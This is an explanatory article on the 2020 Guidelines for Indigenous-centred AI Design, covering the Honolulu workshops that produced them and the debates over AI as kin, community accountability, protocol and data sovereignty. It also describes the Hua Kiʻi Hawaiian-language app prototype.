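# The Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design (Version 1, 2020)

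## What the guidelines are and how the workshops led to them

The Guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI Design are seven recommendations for people who develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems with Indigenous communities. They take up three pages of the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), a collection of about 200 pages edited by Jason Edward Lewis. The collection also contains essays, stories, poems, artworks and reports on a software prototype. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, a mostly Indigenous group of scholars, artists and technologists, produced it after two workshops in Honolulu in 2019. The guidelines are unsigned, and the group as a whole holds the copyright.

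The guidelines are for any person, company or government that wants to develop AI responsibly with Indigenous communities. The working group expected them to be useful elsewhere too, because in its view every AI system expresses cultural values. It used "ethical" to mean in line with Indigenous perspectives on what it means to live a good life. The group hoped that Indigenous communities would use the text as a starting point for writing their own guidelines, and that non-Indigenous technologists and policy-makers would use it to start a conversation with communities about working together. It warned that reading the guidelines is no substitute for engaging with those communities.

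In brief, the seven guidelines are:

1. Locality: design AI in partnership with specific Indigenous communities, so that it helps care for them while staying connected to the wider world.
2. Relationality and Reciprocity: build in an understanding of how humans and non-humans depend on one another, and let each community decide what place an AI system has among its relationships.
3. Responsibility, Relevance and Accountability: make systems answer first to the communities they are for.
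4. Develop Governance Guidelines from Indigenous Protocols: base the rules for the use, role and rights of AI on customary rules of conduct.
5. Recognize the Cultural Nature of all Computational Technology: know the cultural assumptions behind a design, and make room for others.
6. Apply Ethical Design to the Extended Stack: judge every layer of a system, from the mining of its materials to their return to the earth.
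7. Respect and Support Data Sovereignty: leave communities in control of data about them.

The numbers carry no ranking. The group states that the first guideline weighs no more than the last.

### Three senses of "protocol"

The position paper uses "protocol", a word in the working group's name, in three senses. In Indigenous communities, protocol is guidance for starting, maintaining and changing relationships with other people and with animals, rocks or wind. It can cover a formal ceremony or the way a grandchild behaves towards a grandparent, and each nation or community has its own. In computing, a protocol is an agreed standard that lets software communicate with hardware, or data move around a network. The group stresses that such standards contain assumptions about proper behaviour, including what counts as data, which operations are worth doing and what makes a transaction successful.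 In a laboratory, a protocol is the step-by-step method for an experiment.

The group gives an example that combines the customary and laboratory senses. Researchers in New Zealand based their procedures for handling human brain tissue on tikanga, Māori customary knowledge and practice. One of those researchers, the neurobiologist Melanie Cheung, attended both workshops.

In the Radical AI podcast interview *Indigenous AI 101 with Jason Edward Lewis*, Lewis recalled that the project could have been about Indigenous "epistemology" (how people know what they know) or "cosmology" (their place in the universe). The organisers preferred "protocol" because it emphasised doing things the right way and because scientists and engineers already used the word. Lewis also wanted to resist the habit of treating Indigenous knowledge as something from the past, and described protocols as rules for living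 now. Another reason, he told Davidson (2020), who wrote the main funder's announcement of the paper, was that many Indigenous cultures already have protocols for dealing respectfully with non-humans, and these might help people understand what they are creating AI for.

The word "protocol" can mislead, though, because it means such different things to Indigenous people and to computer scientists. Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) included a glossary partly for this reason in *Out of the Black Box*, an Australian Aboriginal follow-up to the workshops. They also insist that customary protocols are specific, such as where a young person should direct their voice and gaze in front of an Elder of the opposite gender. By that standard, the seven guidelines are general principles rather than protocols. A developer following them would go to a community to learn its protocols.

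### The first workshop

Lewis, a Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan professor at Concordia University in Montreal, spent about a year preparing the first workshop with co-organisers Angie Abdilla and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones. Abdilla, a Trawlwoolway woman, runs the Australian consultancy Old Ways, New. Parker Jones, who is Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian), researches biological and artificial intelligence at Oxford. The local organiser was the historian Noelani Arista, who is also Kanaka Maoli and was one of Lewis's co-authors on the 2018 essay "Making Kin with the Machines".

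Most of the money came from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, through a programme on AI and society that Facebook also supported. Other contributors were Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, Abdilla's firm, and Lewis's research partnership, the Initiative for Indigenous Futures.

An early notice, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops*, planned for about twenty participants, some of whom would later write a white paper. Thirty-five people eventually accepted invitations, though the published list has 34 names and Old Ways, New's *indigenous protocol artificial position paper released* gives the number as forty. They came from Indigenous communities in Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific, with one Basque organiser and several non-Indigenous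 collaborators. The organisers wanted an Indigenous majority so that a first, "internal" conversation could start from the concerns of particular communities. They wrote that in "global" policy discussions, Indigenous voices get lost and outsiders pick out the pieces of Indigenous knowledge that suit them.

The core question was "From an Indigenous perspective, what should our relationship with AI be?" Participants met on 1 March 2019 at Ka Waiwai, a Hawaiian cultural centre in Honolulu, and began the day with an ʻawa ceremony of welcome. In the afternoon they split into five groups for a futuring exercise that Michelle Brown, one of the organisers, had written. Each group pictured a gathering of its community 50 to 100 years ahead, with people using some object or entity to relate to AI. The groups considered what it was made of, how people engaged with it, and how it was connected to their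 past and present.

The discussion that followed produced about two dozen notes, which the position paper prints without organising them. They do not all agree. One equates thanking a system with thanking a relative, while another records a worry that elders might end up talking only to non-human surrogates. Several describe AI as a creative medium, and one proposes the Anishinaabe skabe, an unobtrusive but respected helper at ceremonies, as a model for what AI could be.

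The participants then sorted this material into seven clusters: the meaning of ethics in AI; directives and protocols as related to purpose; the ontologies (accounts of what exists) used to build systems; access and power; governance; prototypes; and a last, open-ended one headed "AI as…", with entries such as medicine, archiving and helper. On the second day, at a visualisation laboratory at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, seven groups took a cluster each and condensed the whole into five themes:

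- Hardware and software sovereignty: controlling the AI systems that communities use, so that they can trust them.
- How to build anything ethically: designing systems that reflect Indigenous ideas of kinship with non-humans.
- Language, landscape and culture: building respect for territory into AI, so that it helps people care for land instead of exploiting it.
- Art practice as value practice: using art to share knowledge and to imagine how AI should develop.
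- AI as skabe: finding a relationship of mutual care, with AI neither slave nor tyrant.

### From themes to guidelines

Thirteen people returned to Honolulu on 26 May for a writing residency of about a week in two private houses. One group built a prototype, the Hawaiian language app Hua Kiʻi. Another wrote "vignettes", creative and speculative pieces about future AI. A third wrote about the project's context and organised the whole paper. By the end of the residency, they had rough drafts of most of the paper.

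In its account of that week, the group does not say who drafted the guidelines or how five themes became seven recommendations. The acknowledgements list Lewis as editor, along with a managing editor, assistant editors and advisors, but do not credit anyone with the guidelines. Any connection between the workshop notes and the finished text must therefore be inferred from the wording, and some of these inferences are much stronger than others.

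Guideline 5 has the firmest link to the workshop notes. It contains the sentence "Computation is a cultural material," and "Computation as a cultural material" appears in the notes under prototypes. The phrase may not have originated in the workshop, since it is also a heading in the project's reading list, which includes works the organisers drew on beforehand. Data sovereignty, the subject of guideline 7, is the first entry in the notes' governance cluster, but it too was an established idea by 2019. A raw note on guardianship is perhaps better evidence of a link. It says that "we don't own any of the data" and that values and customs guide its use, and guideline 7 ends with a call for a fundamental review of the concepts of ownership and property.

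The link to guideline 6 is looser. Someone wrote "AI Safety: Responsibility to put things back" under ontologies, and the guideline covers a system's materials until they return to the earth. The two may be related, but it is unclear what "things" refers to in the note.

The other guidelines resemble the workshop themes more in subject than in wording. Guideline 1, like the theme of language, landscape and culture, deals with territory. Guideline 2 deals with kinship, and the word "reciprocity" was part of the skabe theme's original title. Guideline 3 says AI systems should be accountable, and the governance notes describe accountability as something people owe to the past, present and future of their communities. The same notes describe tapu as rules that grow out of knowledge of a place or process, and guideline 4 likewise derives protocol from knowledge grounded in locality. There were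 seven clusters and there are seven guidelines, but this is probably a coincidence, because the two lists do not correspond one to one. The governance cluster alone has material for at least three of the guidelines.

Art is the only theme without its own guideline, even though the organisers had made sure to include a substantial group of artists and regarded art as a primary way of communicating knowledge in many Indigenous cultures. This may be because the theme concerns how people imagine AI and share what they know, which is hard to turn into an instruction about a system. Art also appears elsewhere in the paper, in the vignettes and illustrations.

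Lewis later gave a partial account of the drafting. He told Radical AI that CIFAR usually received a policy paper from such projects, but the group did not think one would fit. It chose instead to produce a collection in which people wrote in whatever form suited them, plus a few unsigned texts that everyone could approve. He said the guidelines set out approaches that the group felt "pretty comfortable" the Indigenous communities present would endorse. That is more cautious than the University of Hawaiʻi's 2020 news report, which presents the guidelines as the issues participants agreed were most important. There is no record of a vote or ranking, and Lewis was describing the drafters' confidence rather than a decision by any community.

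The opening of the guidelines explains that "Indigenous" serves as "connective tissue rather than descriptive skin", and nearly the whole sentence recurs in an essay that Lewis signed. He probably wrote that passage, or at least helped write it, but this is little evidence of who wrote the seven guidelines themselves. Abdilla and Parker Jones, who organised the first workshop with him, are not on the participant list for the second.

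### Shared knowledge and separate voices

Outsiders cannot reconstruct the drafting partly because the participants chose to protect what they had told one another. The first workshop's schedule set aside three sessions for "Protecting Indigenous Cultural Knowledge", because many participants were worried about appropriation and misuse. They agreed to keep the audio recordings for internal use only, and to have everyone review the position paper before publication so that it would not reveal knowledge meant to stay within the group. The review also gave people who had missed the residency a say in the final text, although the paper does not record what, if anything, they changed.

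In the introduction to the position paper, the contributors state that none of them speaks for their own community or for Indigenous peoples in general, and that there is no single "Indigenous perspective". Lewis made the same point about individuals in The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), where he laughed at the idea of representing Hawaiian perspectives. He said that his co-author Archer Pechawis brings his particular experience as a Cree person, not the view of the Cree. The contributors also concede in the introduction that many voices were missing, and the list of communities includes none from Africa, Asia or South America.

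Those who did attend disagreed about whether machines should hold traditional knowledge. Some wanted to create "holographic aunties", computer systems that future generations could consult for that knowledge. Lewis told Radical AI that others would never do that with an aunt of theirs, and feared that preserving the knowledge in machines would become an excuse for neglecting the people who carry it. The guidelines do not settle the disagreement. Guideline 2 leaves the status of an AI system to each community's protocols, so both sides could accept it. This makes broad agreement easier to reach, but it leaves some of the hardest choices to whoever applies the guidelines.

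### What became of "v.1"

The label "v.1" marked the guidelines as a first iteration. The working group expected people to adapt and update them as they circulated, to reflect the needs of specific nations and communities. Lewis reasoned that communities could begin without the group's text, but that beginning is hard.

In 2026, neither the homepage of the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group nor the page for its *Position Paper* listed a second version of the guidelines. The homepage was not a reliable record of recent activity, since it still announced events from 2021 as upcoming, but it did point to a successor project.

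The Australian work that Abdilla and colleagues describe comes closest to an adaptation of the guidelines. In March 2021 they held an online "incubator" for Aboriginal researchers and practitioners, under the authority of an Elder, Aunty Bronwyn Penrith. Three of the paper's four authors had attended the first Honolulu workshop, and none had attended the second. They judged the 2020 work a good ethical starting point but not specific enough for software engineers. Their remedy was to translate in stages, from an insight to an ethic, then to a standard, a programming protocol and finally code.

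The team tried this on genetic computing, in which a program "breeds" algorithms over many generations and tends to lose diversity. To decide which algorithms could mate, they used the marriage rules of one team member's Murri kinship system, which were developed to keep small populations healthy. They gave the testing to non-Indigenous coders, after briefing them carefully, to see what would go wrong. The coders left death out of the cycle, so the population grew too large. They then culled it by keeping the "fittest", several clans died out, and the coders refilled them with random algorithms. The results matched those of random selection. A second attempt gave each clan a territory and each algorithm a lifespan of three generations, but it failed because the coders needed knowledge about birth rates that belongs to women, and only a man was briefing them.

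The trial cannot show whether the marriage rules would improve genetic computing, because no run followed the whole kinship system and there was no Indigenous-run version for comparison. It is more persuasive as a warning about written guidance, since the coders had explicit instructions and still filled the gaps with their own assumptions. The team concluded that an Indigenous person with the right authority must stay involved throughout. They also came to doubt that a comprehensive list of Indigenous AI protocols was the right goal, and proposed a continuous process of engagement instead. Their work was a regional experiment across several peoples rather than a community's rewritten version of the seven guidelines.

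Other works show weaker links to the guidelines. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) cites the working group's paper as a more specific guide for AI than general rules for research with Indigenous peoples, but its authors worked from engagement principles they had set out elsewhere. Abdilla also co-wrote a later Australian statement, *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a separate gathering of more than forty people in Sydney.

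Lewis moved from writing principles to building teams. By early 2022 he had told The Good Robot about a trial workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that brought together an Anishinaabe artist, an Anishinaabe language keeper and a computer scientist. The successor project, Abundant Intelligences, does this on a larger scale. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for a 2024 conference by Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues, describes it as a six-year research programme led by Lewis and the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga, with 48 researchers and collaborators in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. The programme is organised into "Pods", local teams in which knowledge holders and language keepers design AI prototypes alongside engineers and artists. Three Pods were running at the time, one in Hawaiʻi, and two more were in development.

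## Locality, relationships, responsibility and protocol

Guideline 4 builds on the first three. In it, the working group writes that protocol develops out of knowledge "grounded in locality, relationality and responsibility", the subjects of guidelines 1, 2 and 3. Developers therefore need to know which community a system is for, how that community understands its relationships, and who the system must be accountable to before they set governance rules.

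### Guideline 1: Locality

Under guideline 1, designers should work in partnership with specific Indigenous communities, so that a system can respond to those communities and help care for them. The system should also connect to "global contexts" because, according to the working group, Indigenous knowledge is often rooted in particular territories but is also useful for thinking about global problems.

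The view of knowledge behind this predates the guidelines. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) explain that Indigenous epistemologies do not treat generalisation as a higher form of thought. They describe knowledge as what allows a person to "walk a good path through the territory". Software engineers, by contrast, tend to value methods that work the same way everywhere.

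For a designer, the main change is that the partnership comes before the choice of task, and the community helps decide what to build, or whether to build anything. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a project that fits this pattern. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in a small town in the north of New Zealand, had been recording its community for three decades when it began building speech technology. In ten days it collected more than 200,000 phrases from 2,500 people, or 300 hours of labelled speech. It used its data to build speech recognition and a transcription service for the Māori language. It now shares its expertise to help other Indigenous communities build tools they design themselves, which is one practical meaning of a link to global contexts.

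A company that localises a product translates the menus and perhaps adjusts some examples, but the product's purpose stays the same. Translation alone would not satisfy guideline 1. Sapignoli and Hudson distinguish "adapting" AI, or modifying a system that arrives from elsewhere, from "indigenising" it, or designing it around a community's values from the beginning. Adaptation might satisfy the guideline if the community has real power over what changes. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* that AI can help revive a language or deepen an old injustice, depending on whether developers include Indigenous knowledge from the start.

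Guideline 1 is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which a company trains once on text from many places and offers in the same form to everybody. By the time a community sees the model, the company has already made most of the design decisions. No such model can meet the guideline if it is read strictly, but it can also be read more loosely, as applying to whatever a community builds with the model.

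Te Taka Keegan, who once led the development of Google's Māori-language interface, took a position close to the looser reading. Sapignoli and Hudson report that he concluded an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much. He proposed adapting existing models by giving them controlled access to collections of Māori knowledge in repositories that Māori govern. His research project's aim narrowed from decolonising AI to gaining authority over as many parts of the process as possible. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the original model's assumptions in place.

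It also leaves communities with a choice that *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (by Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues) calls a paradox of participation. If they share their knowledge with a general model, they lose control of it, and if they refuse, the model is developed without them. Archer Pechawis, the Plains Cree co-author of "Making Kin with the Machines", had already raised the problem of scale in 2018. Indigenous people make up about 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States, so even in the best case their own AI would be a tiny fraction of the world's. The guidelines do little about the rest, because a company that doesn't want to work with Indigenous communities can ignore the guidelines, and its model reaches those communities anyway.

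There is some evidence that working locally changes what people ask about AI. Sapignoli and Hudson describe three gatherings held in New Zealand in 2020. At one, in a university meeting room, participants discussed risks and benefits. At the other two, one during the restoration of a carved post and one during a kava ceremony, people asked where AI came from and whether any gods were associated with it. The activities also differed, so location may not explain the contrast. A designer who only holds meetings on campus could still miss questions about AI's origin and gods.

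### Guideline 2: Relationality and reciprocity

Guideline 2 sets two requirements, one for what AI systems do and one for what they are. The first is that designers should build systems to understand how humans and non-humans depend on one another. "Understanding, supporting and encoding these relationships" is to be a primary design goal, so designers cannot leave it until the system works. A program for managing a river, for example, would have to represent the fish, the water and the people with duties towards them, as well as the customers. A plan that supplied every customer but broke those duties would count as a failure.

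Pechawis explains that the Plains Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate, and that the division can shift. A record player is animate but a radio is not, and certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them. A programmer who encoded each object with a permanent label would misclassify the toys. Software can handle categories that change with use, but only if someone who knows the language explains when they change. The outside coders in the Australian kinship trial had the same problem.

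The word "reciprocity" appears in the title of guideline 2 but not in its text. "Making Kin with the Machines" better explains what it involves. Noelani Arista tells the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose buried body the first kalo (taro) plant grew. A second child received the same name. People care for the plant, their elder brother, and it feeds them. Arista suggests thinking of AI as "ʻĀIna", a play on ʻāina, the Hawaiian word for land, and treating it like other things that nourish people. By this standard, the usual relationship with AI is badly out of balance, because AI serves as a tool or slave that increases the mana (power and prestige) of its developers.

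### From kin to the circle of relationships

The second demand, also from the 2018 essay, concerns AI's place among a community's relationships. Lewis and colleagues wrote the essay in reply to Joichi Ito's manifesto "Resisting Reduction". They agreed with Ito that everything is connected, but objected that he still put human flourishing first. They instead proposed a wider "circle of relationships" that would include non-human kin, from background programs and robot dogs to AI.

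Arista, Pechawis and Suzanne Kite each argued for this from the knowledge of their own people, in different ways. Pechawis started from wahkohtowin, the Cree circle of kinship, in which all things have a place. He reported that when he raised the idea at a dinner party for mostly Native friends from several nations, most of them opposed accepting AI as kin, some vehemently. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, was more open and immediately turned to forms of address, such as nisîmis for an AI that was a younger sibling. Asked whether he would accept an AI into his own circle, he said "yes, but with a proviso", and pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He and Pechawis both expected many Cree people to refuse outright.

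Kite, who is Lakota, declined to argue about which entities qualify as relations. In the Lakota cosmology Kite describes, spirits come from elsewhere and humans cannot create them, so the familiar story of engineers bringing a machine to life makes little sense. One can still ask whether machines already contain spirits, since in this cosmology stones are ancestors that see and speak, and AI is made partly of materials from the earth.

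None of these arguments requires proof that an AI system is conscious. According to the essay, conscious machines were a long way off. Lewis later developed a similar view of intelligence with Whaanga and Yolgörmez in *Abundant intelligences* (2024). The paper criticises a well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments, because it makes intelligence the property of one self-contained agent and neglects the relations into which that agent arrives. If this criticism is right, developers cannot learn how intelligent a system is from its test scores alone, and would also have to look at how it behaves among the people and other beings around it.

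The guidelines are more cautious than the essay and do not use the word "kin". The working group states that AI systems are part of the circle of relationships, and that their "place and status" depend on each community and its protocols for admitting new entities. One community could therefore treat an AI system as a relative while another treats it as equipment. The group takes no position on whether AI is kin or has moral standing (whether its interests matter for their own sake).

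This is not quite neutral, though. The introduction to the position paper that Lewis edited asks whether AI should have a place in the circle, while guideline 2 assumes it has one. Pechawis's dinner guests could accept the guideline only if being part of the circle means just that people have to deal with AI and it affects them.

The possible answers in the workshop notes vary widely. According to one note, "AI doesn't have to be a person", and according to another, a virtual relation need not look human. Two others are questions about how to model a relationship that is "not servant-like" and what responsibilities people would have to an AI they adopted. The creative pieces in the position paper are just as varied. Michelle Brown imagines an elder, part eel and part AI, who teaches Basque students how to relate to the world around them. Lewis imagines three AIs growing up with young Hawaiians,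 and Ashley Cordes presents a shell necklace as an offering to AIs.

The most practical of these models is the skabe, or oskabewis, the Anishinaabe ceremonial helper that the workshop placed between slave and tyrant. The helper is generous and engaged, and the community acknowledges the help. Lewis records that Anishinaabe participants also spoke of the obligations people would owe such an AI in return. Because the model describes a role, a community could use it without deciding what kind of being an AI is. A designer could conclude from it that the system should assist people without taking over and that its contribution should be visible. A human helper can be thanked, fed or released from duty, but it is less clear how people would meet such obligations to software. Kite's argument suggests one answer, which is to care for the land and materials that went into the machine.

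### Objections to AI as kin

One of Pechawis's guests wrote to him afterwards that AI was already an "exploitative, capitalist technology", and that this was a bad start for making it kin. Pechawis accepted the concern but still held that Cree understanding makes these machines kin, and that the task is to imagine relationships with them that are not based on fear. The best reply to the guest is that kinship would be a standard for criticising how companies build AI, as it is in Arista's essay. But this reply does not address ownership, because a company can alter or withdraw its model whenever it likes, and the community that has adopted it as a relative has no say.

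The strongest recent objection comes from an Australian study, Carlson and Worrell's *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (2026). They showed Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people a picture of an "AI Elder", an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asked whether such a thing could be useful, for example for reconnecting to culture. Participants bluntly asked whom this Elder would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have a real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell conclude that people trust Elders because of their relationships and accountability over time, and that AI cannot carry obligations or be connected to Country, the Aboriginal term for land and all that belongs to it.

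*Relational Futures*, by Carlson and Worrell, reports preliminary findings from a small study in which 36 people answered the survey and 22 joined yarning circles, a form of group conversation. An Elder is also about the most demanding role one could propose for a machine. People who reject an AI Elder might accept an AI helper, and guideline 2 would let a community make that distinction. The point about obligation is still serious for any version of AI as kin, because a relationship in which only one side can owe anything is hardly reciprocal. Defenders can answer that taro and stones are relatives even though they do not carry obligations as a person does either. That answer works for people who already hold such relationships, but it gives nobody else a reason to extend them to a commercial product.

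Other critics worry that talk of relationships will lead people to mistake software for a person. In *On the “Danger” of Subject–Subject Relationships*, the Decolonial Futures collective responds to the charge that such approaches are dangerous. Its members write that they don't project human traits onto AI or befriend it, but treat it as a presence that shapes people as much as people shape it. The distinction is useful, but the statement offers no way to tell when a user has started treating AI as a person or a friend.

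In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) come closer to a test by proposing "relational impact assessments" of the bonds that products create, and they try one on a companion AI already in use. They draw on feminist and posthumanist theory rather than Indigenous thought, and do not claim that current AI is conscious. In IP-AI's *How do we Indigenously Interact with AI?*, Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani, a Hawaiian teacher of chant who took part in the first workshop, assumes that AI is an extension of human curiosity and reasons that she therefore has to create a relationship to it.

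### Guideline 3: Responsibility, relevance and accountability

Guideline 3 applies to AI that Indigenous communities build themselves, and to AI that other people build with them or for them. Such a system should give the community relevant support, act responsibly towards it and answer to it "first and foremost". The working group bases this on the observation that Indigenous people are often concerned primarily with their responsibilities to their communities.

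The guideline makes more sense as a duty of the people who build and run the system. Taken literally, it requires the software itself to be accountable, which Carlson and Worrell think is impossible for AI. Builders and operators would agree in advance who in the community can demand an explanation, order a change or shut the system down. They would also judge the system by whether it helped with something the community wanted. For example, if a community asked for help transcribing old recordings, a chatbot would not be relevant support, even if it worked perfectly.

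Guideline 3 barely applies to systems that affect Aboriginal people but were not developed by, with or for an Aboriginal community. One example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme of automated decisions about welfare debts, which affected many Aboriginal people and which Carlson and Worrell mention as a case with devastating consequences. Yet participants in the Australian study saw a particular risk that AI would worsen existing inequalities in welfare, health and social services.

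Guideline 3 also treats a community as a single party, although people within communities disagree. Some of the Australian participants were willing to refuse AI altogether, while one said "My biggest concern is that we get left behind." If a council approves a language app and a group of elders objects to putting the recordings in it, the developers cannot be accountable to "the community" until someone decides which of them speaks for it. The developers may be tempted to pick whoever agrees with them. The position paper's contributors could not settle the dispute, since they disclaimed any right to speak for their peoples.

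Many communities have their own ways of settling disagreements, and outsiders should probably use them. The workshop notes on governance list the Haudenosaunee structure of consensus as one example. Maui Hudson led the Māori project on which Keegan worked. Its workshops opened with prayer and formal greetings, and people shared food and introduced themselves through their ancestral connections. Sapignoli and Hudson report that this drew in community members who would otherwise have hesitated to join a technical discussion. One such event in August 2022 brought together about 80 people. This suggests that the form of a consultation affects who speaks, although the assessment is an organiser's own and attending a workshop is not the same as consenting to a system.

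Michael Running Wolf's short story "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", included in the position paper, shows what can happen when a community's interests conflict with those of other users. In the story, Hawaiʻi has regained its sovereignty and requires every visitor to use an AI guide. The app teaches visitors the islands' history and customs, and the system penalises them for speaking languages other than Hawaiian in most public settings. It also uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. Such an app could be fully accountable to Hawaiians while keeping tourists under constant surveillance. The phrase "first and foremost" puts the community's interests first but sets no minimum for everyone else. The do-no-harm rule in guideline 6 might supply one, although the working group does not connect the two.

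### Guideline 4: Protocol as governance

Guideline 4 would turn these commitments into rules by making customary protocol the foundation for governance frameworks that guide the "use, role and rights of AI entities in society". The working group sees a need to adapt existing protocols and develop new ones for designing, building and deploying AI.

As an example of what adapting a protocol could mean, Hawaiian participants described making a fishing net, which involves many layers of permission, appreciation and reciprocity, expressed in prayer, chant and song. Lewis presents this as a possible model for making hardware and software. A developer following this model would ask permission at each stage of a project, rather than only at the start as in most consent procedures, and could be refused at any stage.

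The working group does not say who has the authority to adapt a protocol. Kite's discussion of the huŋká, a Lakota ceremony for making relatives, shows why this matters. The ceremony is for humans, and in an early ethnographer's account, people who want to take part should first consider whether they can provide the feasts, and should give away all their possessions. Kite finds in the ceremony a framework for reciprocal relations with all beings. A Lakota artist can propose this to other Lakota people, who may or may not accept it. A software company that borrowed the ceremony for a product launch would be doing the cherry-picking that the workshop organisers feared. The safest reading of guideline 4 is that the people who hold a protocol adapt it, and developers follow the result.

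It is harder to say whether one protocol can serve several peoples. The working group allows that some protocols may belong to particular communities and others may work across many Indigenous and non-Indigenous ones. Most existing examples are for particular communities. Sapignoli and Hudson list principles of Māori algorithmic sovereignty and 21 elements of Māori knowledge and custom for designing culturally sensitive algorithms, though even these cover many tribes. To apply to more peoples, a protocol has to lose the local detail that made it a protocol. Lewis and colleagues admitted in 2018 that they did not know whether frameworks like theirs could scale into general guidelines, and the position paper's introduction still lists the balance between shared and community-specific values as an open question.

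One objection is that the word "Indigenous" itself generalises too much. Sapignoli and Hudson argue that being Indigenous is a historical position formed through peoples' struggles with states, markets and global institutions, not a fixed cultural essence. They warn that casting Indigenous peoples only as an alternative to everyone else's technology sets them apart and hides how much they already share in making it. One of their examples is the Māori performance group Angitū, which presented a haka about AI at New Zealand's national kapa haka festival in 2025. The group's leader warned of the technology's dangers, especially for children, and also said that the group had composed part of the haka with ChatGPT and then refined it.

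The working group can fairly reply that it uses "Indigenous" as "connective tissue" and sends every developer to a specific community. The first three guidelines also qualify their claims. Indigenous knowledge is "often" local and "often" relational, and Indigenous people are "often" concerned with responsibility to their communities. Guideline 4 has no such qualifier and describes protocol in general as growing from locality, relationships and responsibility. The 2018 essay limited its use of "Indigenous" to frameworks from North America and the Pacific. The guidelines set no such limit, although their authors came from only a few more places. A developer in Kenya or Brazil would have to check whether the description fits local peoples.

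The most far-reaching term in guideline 4 is "rights", which could mean protections that people owe to an AI or permissions that a community grants it, such as access to certain songs. Pechawis imagined inviting some AIs into sacred ceremonies. The guideline itself grants neither kind of right, and a community could decide that AI has none. The words "in society" raise a difficulty because two peoples may use the same commercial model, and one may regard deleting it as a serious act while the other regards it as routine maintenance. Both could be following their own protocols, and guideline 4 has no rule for deciding between them.

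## Culture in computing, the extended stack and data sovereignty

Guidelines 5, 6 and 7 concern the code, physical materials and data that make up an AI system. A community and its partners will find these guidelines harder to follow alone, because they usually start from software, chips and training data that other people made.

### Guideline 5: Computing as culture

Guideline 5 says that every technical system expresses a cultural way of understanding the world, so designers should know their own assumptions, watch for the biases that come with them and find ways to accommodate other people's. It also says that computation is a cultural material, which the position paper's introduction compares to bead and bone. The working group concludes that Indigenous communities need to develop computational methods that put their own practices and values into effect. This requires more than the first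 claim, which an engineer could accept while only checking a product for bias.

Hua Kiʻi, the language app from the second workshop, is a test of both. A user photographs an object with a phone, and the app gives the Hawaiian word for it. The team explains in the collection Lewis edited that the app has three components: a web interface, an image recognition model on a server, and a table that pairs each of the model's English labels with a Hawaiian term. If someone photographs a fire hydrant, the model returns "fire hydrant", and the app looks up that label in the table and displays "paipu kinai ahi".

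All six team members were Indigenous, and none of the developers had worked on such a team before. The team considered the Crow, Gadigal and Northern Cheyenne languages, but chose Hawaiian out of respect for their hosts. The two Hawaiian members, Noelani Arista and the musician and graduate student Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, helped choose the project, plan the interface, compile the dictionary and name the app. On earlier projects, the two had been "consultants", often brought in to make a commercial product look authentic. In the app's name, Hua Kiʻi, "hua" can mean a word or a fruit, and "kiʻi" can mean an image or to pluck. The pun presents the language as a ripe fruit that will go to waste if nobody picks it.

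The team had less control over its materials. It had a week to work and no image collection of its own, so it used MobileNet, an open-source model trained on labelled photographs of everyday objects. The model recognises up to 90 kinds of thing. The team had rejected a model with 1,000 labels because it would return a dog's breed but not just "dog", and it had too many subcategories to translate.

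Even the short list included foreign items such as "ski," which had no Hawaiian equivalent, so somebody would have to invent a word. The app could not recognize objects that matter in Hawaiʻi but were not among the 90. The table also relied on each English label matching one Hawaiian word. The team's design notes give the example of ʻapu, a term for half a coconut used as a vessel, which a model with English labels would at best call a cup or a bowl.

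To fill the table, the team's software scraped an online Hawaiian dictionary, and Arista and Nāhuewai corrected errors and added missing words. Arista points out that Hawaiian dictionaries exist in English, Japanese and French, but none is written in Hawaiian, so readers always approach a word through another language. Mary Kawena Pukui, the Hawaiian scholar behind the last generation of dictionaries, thought dictionaries important but warned that learners also had to understand words "sweetly spoken and sourly meant".

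Arista and Nāhuewai disagreed about the term for "backpack", a small example of what a dictionary leaves out. When they asked on social media, people from the eastern islands preferred one set of words and people from the west another. The two could not leave every such question to elders, because fewer than 300 native speakers remained, by the estimate Arista cites, and the language of the immersion schools differs markedly from theirs. The team planned to let users suggest terms and vote on them, although voting would favour whichever dialect had the most users.

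The team described the result as "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". The app is good evidence for the first claim, since cultural assumptions turned up in the labels, the dictionary and the table even though every builder was Indigenous. It is weaker evidence for the second, because although the team's way of working improved the words and the name, the recognition model would have worked the same way for any language. To change that, the team would have needed to train its own model with hundreds of pictures of each object. A newer model would recognise far more than 90 things, but people would still have chosen its categories.

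The prototype also shows that a small team can build a working app in a week from free software. The team reported no trials with learners, so it is unclear whether Hua Kiʻi helps anyone learn Hawaiian. A Northern Cheyenne version got as far as listing five likely translations of each label for a person to review.

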